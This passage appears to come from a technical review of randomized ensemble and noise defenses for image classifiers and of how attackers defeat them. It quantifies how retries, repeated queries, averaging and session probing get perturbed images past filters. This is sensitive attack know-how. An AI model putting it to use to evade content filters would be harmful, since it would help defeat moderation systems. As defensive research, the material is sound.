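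The attack, a multi-line search from 2010, uses only the predicted labels. It changes the input along several directions and finds the decision boundary along each by binary search, using the returned label to choose which half of the interval to keep. A random label can make it keep the wrong half. If the system returns its less likely label on 10 percent of queries, a ten-step search gets the more likely label at every step only 35 percent of the time. If the attacker sends each query nine times and takes the majority label, that rises to 99 percent. Under these assumptions, randomness makes the attack use nine times as many queries but doesn't stop it.

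The test thus measures how well RESSAP disrupts one search procedure. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues did not test RESSAP against ARC, LCA or averaged-loss attacks, which assume that the attacker knows the ensemble's members. They acknowledge that they used only synthetic data and did not compare RESSAP with other robust defenses.

### Defenses that resemble randomized ensembles

A mixture of experts is a group of networks plus a gate that sets how much each network contributes to an answer. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) combine nine ResNet-18s this way in *Divided We Fall*. They first train one network on clean images, four on single-step attacks and four on PGD, and then train all nine together with the gate. They report more than 90 percent accuracy on clean images. They also report that, under single-step attacks and PGD, their model is more accurate on CIFAR-10 and SVHN than two earlier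 mixture-of-experts defenses.

The word "randomized" in the paper's subtitle refers to the training, which randomly varies the strength of the attacks. For each query, the system runs all nine networks and combines their outputs with weights that the gate computes from the image. Meymani and Razavi-Far state that this process is deterministic, so ARC and LCA have no random draw to exploit, and PGD through the whole system is a suitable attack. Because it runs every network, the system also lacks the computational advantage of a randomized ensemble.

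The two earlier defenses, SoE and ADVMoE, use only one or a few experts per image. This resembles drawing a random member of an ensemble, but the gate chooses experts based on the image, so an attacker who alters the image can also alter the choice.

At inference, *CEAR* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to each image, runs every network in an ensemble, and combines their outputs. The paper argues that an attacker can average away noise added to a network's scores by querying repeatedly. It considers input noise harder to overcome because it makes the scores themselves random. But an attacker can use EOT to target the average over noisy copies without recovering the noise-free image's scores, so a credible test of CEAR has to include EOT.

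A *Rashomon set* consists of the many different models that perform almost equally well on the same task, and it could supply members for a randomized ensemble. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) attacked each of ten such models and tested the perturbations on the other nine. The perturbations greatly reduced the targeted model's accuracy but transferred poorly to the rest. The paper also warns that releasing more models can leak more information about the training data.

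DVERGE had passed the same kind of transfer test before joint attacks produced perturbations that fooled all its members on most images. The ten models also share a frozen backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the input, so a perturbation that distorts those features could affect all of them. Attacking the ten models together, for example with LCA, would test this directly.

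## What if the attacker can try more than once?

Expected accuracy measures how well the defense does against an attacker who submits one altered image and faces one fresh, hidden draw. Many systems allow more than one attempt. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter can resubmit it each time the filter blocks it, and needs to succeed only once.

Suppose a perturbation fools a randomized ensemble with probability $p$, which is the total sampling weight of the members it fools. If the system draws a new member for every query, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

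$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The table gives this probability in percent.

| | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.1$ | 10 | 41 | 88 |
| $p=0.5$ | 50 | 97 | over 99.99 |

A deterministic classifier gives a repeated image the same answer every time, so more attempts with that image make no difference.

Retries make a weak member dangerous even if its sampling weight is small. In the BAT ensemble that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained on CIFAR-10 for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD could fool the second member on every image. That member had a weight of about 0.1, so an attacker targeting only that member with 20 tries per image would cut the ensemble's accuracy to at most 12 percent.

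With unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds on every image where at least one member can be fooled. The ensemble is then no more robust than its least robust member, and adding members can only make it worse. Even two attempts can remove the advantage of mixing. In the earlier example, the members had risks of 0.50 and 0.54, and their equal mixture had a risk of 0.47. With two attempts, the mixture's risk rises to at least 0.505, so the defender would do better to use the first member alone.

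### A security game with one submission per image

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) defines robustness through a game modeled on those in cryptography. The attacker receives a set of natural images, a perturbation budget and some or all of the classifier's details. They may ask the system to classify any image as often as they like, but to score, they must formally submit $N$ altered images.

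The system runs the classifier with fresh randomness for each submission. The attacker succeeds if the altered image is within the budget and receives the target label. In the untargeted version, any label that differs from the classifier's label for the original image counts. The attacker's score is the number of successes divided by $N$.

The attacker may submit only one altered version of each original image. Sharad and colleagues include this rule because changing a few pixels of a successful image usually gives another successful image, and the attacker should get credit for only one. But the rule also prevents retries. If every submitted image has a 10 percent chance of success, the attacker's expected success rate under the rule is 10 percent, although 20 attempts per image would fool the system on 88 percent of the original images.

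The game also separates practice from the real attack. A wrong label during practice doesn't count as a success, but on a live upload filter it would already let the picture through. The game therefore fits an attacker who practices on a private copy of the system and then has one chance at the real one.

Sharad and colleagues tested a defense that adds random noise to each pixel and then smooths the image. On handwritten digits, the noise made many attacked images fool the classifier in some runs and fail in others, whereas without it each image always succeeded or always failed. They averaged accuracy over 200 runs, so an image that succeeds in a tenth of the runs barely lowers the score, but an attacker who can retry would probably succeed with it.

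### The argument for removing randomness

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The paper compares a random defense with a version that uses the same random seed for every query.

If the random version answers correctly with probability $1-p$, it answers correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^N$. The fixed version repeats its first answer, so its chance of being right all $N$ times is still $1-p$, averaged over the choice of seed. Lucas and colleagues state that the fixed version is at least as likely to be right all $N$ times on every image. This is too strong, because an unlucky seed can make the fixed version wrong on some image every time, while the random version still gets that image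 right most of the time.

To test the argument on randomized smoothing, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped the results into votes, and calculated how often an attacker would get a wrong answer by repeating the query. The random version was less robust than the fixed one for every vote size they tried, including 100 copies. Even a large vote is sometimes wrong by chance. If there are two labels and each copy has a 60 percent chance of being classified correctly, a vote of 101 copies is wrong about 2 percent of the time, so an attacker who requests 100 votes has a better than 85 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

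Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a single attempt by an attacker with full access. They ran PGD against random and fixed versions of three defenses. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies of the image. The two versions were also nearly equal in robustness for a defense that adds noise to an image and then refines it with an energy-based model, which scores how natural the image looks.

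The result was less clear for DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model. It kept 88 percent accuracy with fresh noise, 83 percent when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67 percent with one fixed pattern. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning, but replacing fresh noise with one fixed pattern still lowered accuracy by a substantial 21 points.

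Some of that difference may come from a weak attack on the random versions. Alternating between two patterns amounts to an ensemble of two equally weighted members. If each is as vulnerable as the single pattern tested, an attacker can ignore one and fool the other on 33 percent of images. This limits expected accuracy to $1-0.5\times0.33=0.835$, so an attack that left 83 percent did barely better than attacking one pattern alone. Submitting the same image twice in a row would expose it to both patterns and bring accuracy back down to at most 67 percent.

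Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible, in deployment and in evaluation, and testing a deterministic version of any defense that uses it. One reason is that determinism allows a simple brute-force check. The evaluator picks a random one- to six-dimensional slice of the input space, tests a grid of points in it, and compares the result with that of PGD restricted to the same slice.

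They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense already known to hide useful gradients. Of the images that any of their searches showed to be vulnerable, one run of PGD found only 63 percent, while the grid found 95 percent. On an undefended network, one run of PGD found 92 percent. Randomized ensembles still face the full problem of retries, but this reason for avoiding randomness applies less to them, because an evaluator can run every member at each grid point and calculate the expected loss exactly.

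### Random answers against attackers who can only query

Most of the attacks described so far require the members' parameters. Many companies let users send images to a model but keep its parameters secret, and the case for randomness is stronger there. A score-based attacker submits an image, changes it slightly and submits it again to see whether the score for the correct label has fallen. If the system adds fresh noise each time, the noise may change the score and mislead the attacker.

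*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to every image the system receives. The paper shows that the protection depends on how large this noise is relative to the attacker's trial changes. An attacker can drown out the noise with larger changes, but these estimate the local gradient less accurately. On ImageNet, increasing the trial changes from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of one attack, NES, from 5.1 to 22.8 percent.

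The table gives accuracy on clean images and the failure rates of three attacks on ImageNet, in percent. Each attack had a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and could make up to 10,000 queries. NES and Bandit estimate gradients, while Square Attack tries random square patches and keeps those that help.

| | No attack, accuracy | NES fails | Bandit fails | Square fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
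| Undefended network | 74.9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| With random noise | 73.0 | 24.5 | 53.6 | 10.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 61.6 | 72.4 | 41.6 | 15.9 |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 58.2 | 86.4 | 81.0 | 38.6 |

Qin and colleagues tuned these attacks and let them average up to ten answers to the same query, so the results do not depend on a naive attacker. The noise reduces clean accuracy by only 2 to 3 points, requires no extra runs of the network, and adds to the protection from adversarial training. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reports similar protection against eight query-based attacks. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) reports similar protection from noise added inside the network.

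Averaging does help some attackers. In a separate ImageNet test by Qin and colleagues, with a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 35.3 percent of images when it used single answers and on 17.1 percent when it averaged ten. NES did slightly worse with averaging because the repeated queries left it fewer steps. With ten times as many queries, its failure rate fell from 76.2 to 69.1 percent.

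Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, also found that random noise gave substantial protection. They allowed Square Attack 2,500 queries on 1,000 ImageNet images that a WideResNet had classified correctly. The network kept 1.6 percent accuracy without a defense and 46.4 or 53.3 percent with random noise, depending on the noise level. They also tried three adaptive versions of the attack, but none averaged repeated answers.

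### Attacks that allow for the noise

HopSkipJump is a strong attack on systems that return only a label. It finds the decision boundary by binary search, estimates the boundary's direction from the labels of nearby points, and takes a step. Randomly changing 5 percent of the labels is enough to disrupt it. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) found that this made the median perturbation nearly four times as long on handwritten digits.

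Their own attack, PopSkipJump, estimates how noisy the answers are and calculates how many queries it needs to compensate. If each label is wrong with probability $e$, wherever the query falls, their formula multiplies the number of queries needed to estimate the boundary's direction by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}.$$

This factor is 1.6 for an error rate of 10 percent, 4 for 25 percent and 100 for 45 percent. With 5 or 10 percent of labels changed, PopSkipJump found perturbations as small as those HopSkipJump had found without noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested the attack against dropout (which switches off random neurons), input noise, and random cropping and resizing, and found "almost no extra robustness". Very noisy classifiers could require a million queries per image, which would be impractical against a service that limits or charges for queries.

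PopSkipJump searches for the point where the wrong label becomes as likely as the correct one. An image at that point fools the classifier about half the time, so an attacker who can submit it five times has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mentioned a random choice among classifiers as another source of noisy labels, but did not test a randomized ensemble of separately trained networks. PopSkipJump assumes that the probability of the correct label changes smoothly between two images. In an ensemble, that probability jumps at each member's decision boundary, so the attack might need more queries.

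An attacker can also use repeated queries to detect randomness. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who submits each test input several times and discards any that get inconsistent answers. This raised the attack success rate by 16.7 percent.

Fu and colleagues rejected randomness in their defense for the same reason. Dashed Line Defense alters the reported gap between the two highest scores, so a smaller gap no longer reliably means the attack is making progress. A fixed rule decides whether to report a higher or a lower value. In a random version, a coin toss would decide, so an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared and then use only the higher one, which still follows the true gap. Fu and colleagues say that seeing both values takes five queries on average with a fair coin. The correct average is three,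 because the first query always shows one value and the other takes two more on average. Against attacks that did not repeat queries, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust.

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues also propose a deterministic defense, which alters the reported probabilities to point attackers in a misleading direction. They argue that attackers can overcome random outputs by averaging them or using more queries.

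### When one attempt is all the attacker gets

Expected accuracy is the right measure if a failed attempt ends the attack, for example by alerting a guard or triggering an investigation. Sharad and colleagues found that attacks with full access defeated all three random defenses they tested, but needed more iterations or larger perturbations as the randomness increased. They suggest randomness may still help where the attacker must create the adversarial example in real time or can make only small changes.

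It is also the right measure if the harm depends on how many attempts succeed. Suppose a spammer sends 1,000 copies of an image that fools a deterministic filter. All of them get through. If the defender instead picks one of two filters at random for each copy, with equal probability, and the image fools only one of them, about 500 get through. The spammer is still almost certain to get at least one copy through, but the defender has stopped about half the spam.

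A defender can limit the number of attempts. If a service locks an account after three failures, a perturbation with a 10 percent chance of success on each try gets through 27 percent of the time. The limit works only if the attacker can't easily open more accounts. A service can also search its records for similar queries, but Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, which forces the defender to store and compare a long history.

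### Fixing the draw for an image or a session

A defender can prevent simple retries by reusing the same draw. The table shows how this affects the attacker's probability of at least one success in the two-by-two game, where each perturbation fools one of two equally weighted members.

| When the system draws a member | One attempt | Same image twice | Best two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every query | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
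| Once per image, with a secret key | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Once per session, in secret | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Once for everyone, publicly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The system can fix the draw for each image by computing it from the exact pixel values and a secret key, so that identical copies always go to the same member. But changing one pixel by the smallest possible amount gives a new draw, and the altered image will usually still fool the member that the original fooled. The attacker can therefore keep submitting slightly different copies. If the key leaks, the attacker can search offline for a copy that the system will send to a member it fools. For a member with a weight of 0.1, the search takes about ten copies on average, and the attack then succeeds on the first submission.

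Fixing the draw for each session gives honest users consistent answers, but it lets an attacker learn which member they face. In the two-by-two game, if $\delta_1$ fails, the session must be using $f_2$, so $\delta_2$ will succeed. Two attempts therefore guarantee success, whereas with a fresh draw for every query both would fail a quarter of the time. The attacker may also be able to start new sessions until one uses a weak member.

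A single public seed turns a randomized ensemble into one known network, so the defender loses any benefit from mixing. Lucas and colleagues note that a fixed seed known to the attacker also invalidates randomized smoothing's robustness certificate, because the attacker can target the particular noisy copies that the seed generates. If the defender can run every member, a vote over all of them gives the same answer on every retry, with no random choice for the attacker to discover.
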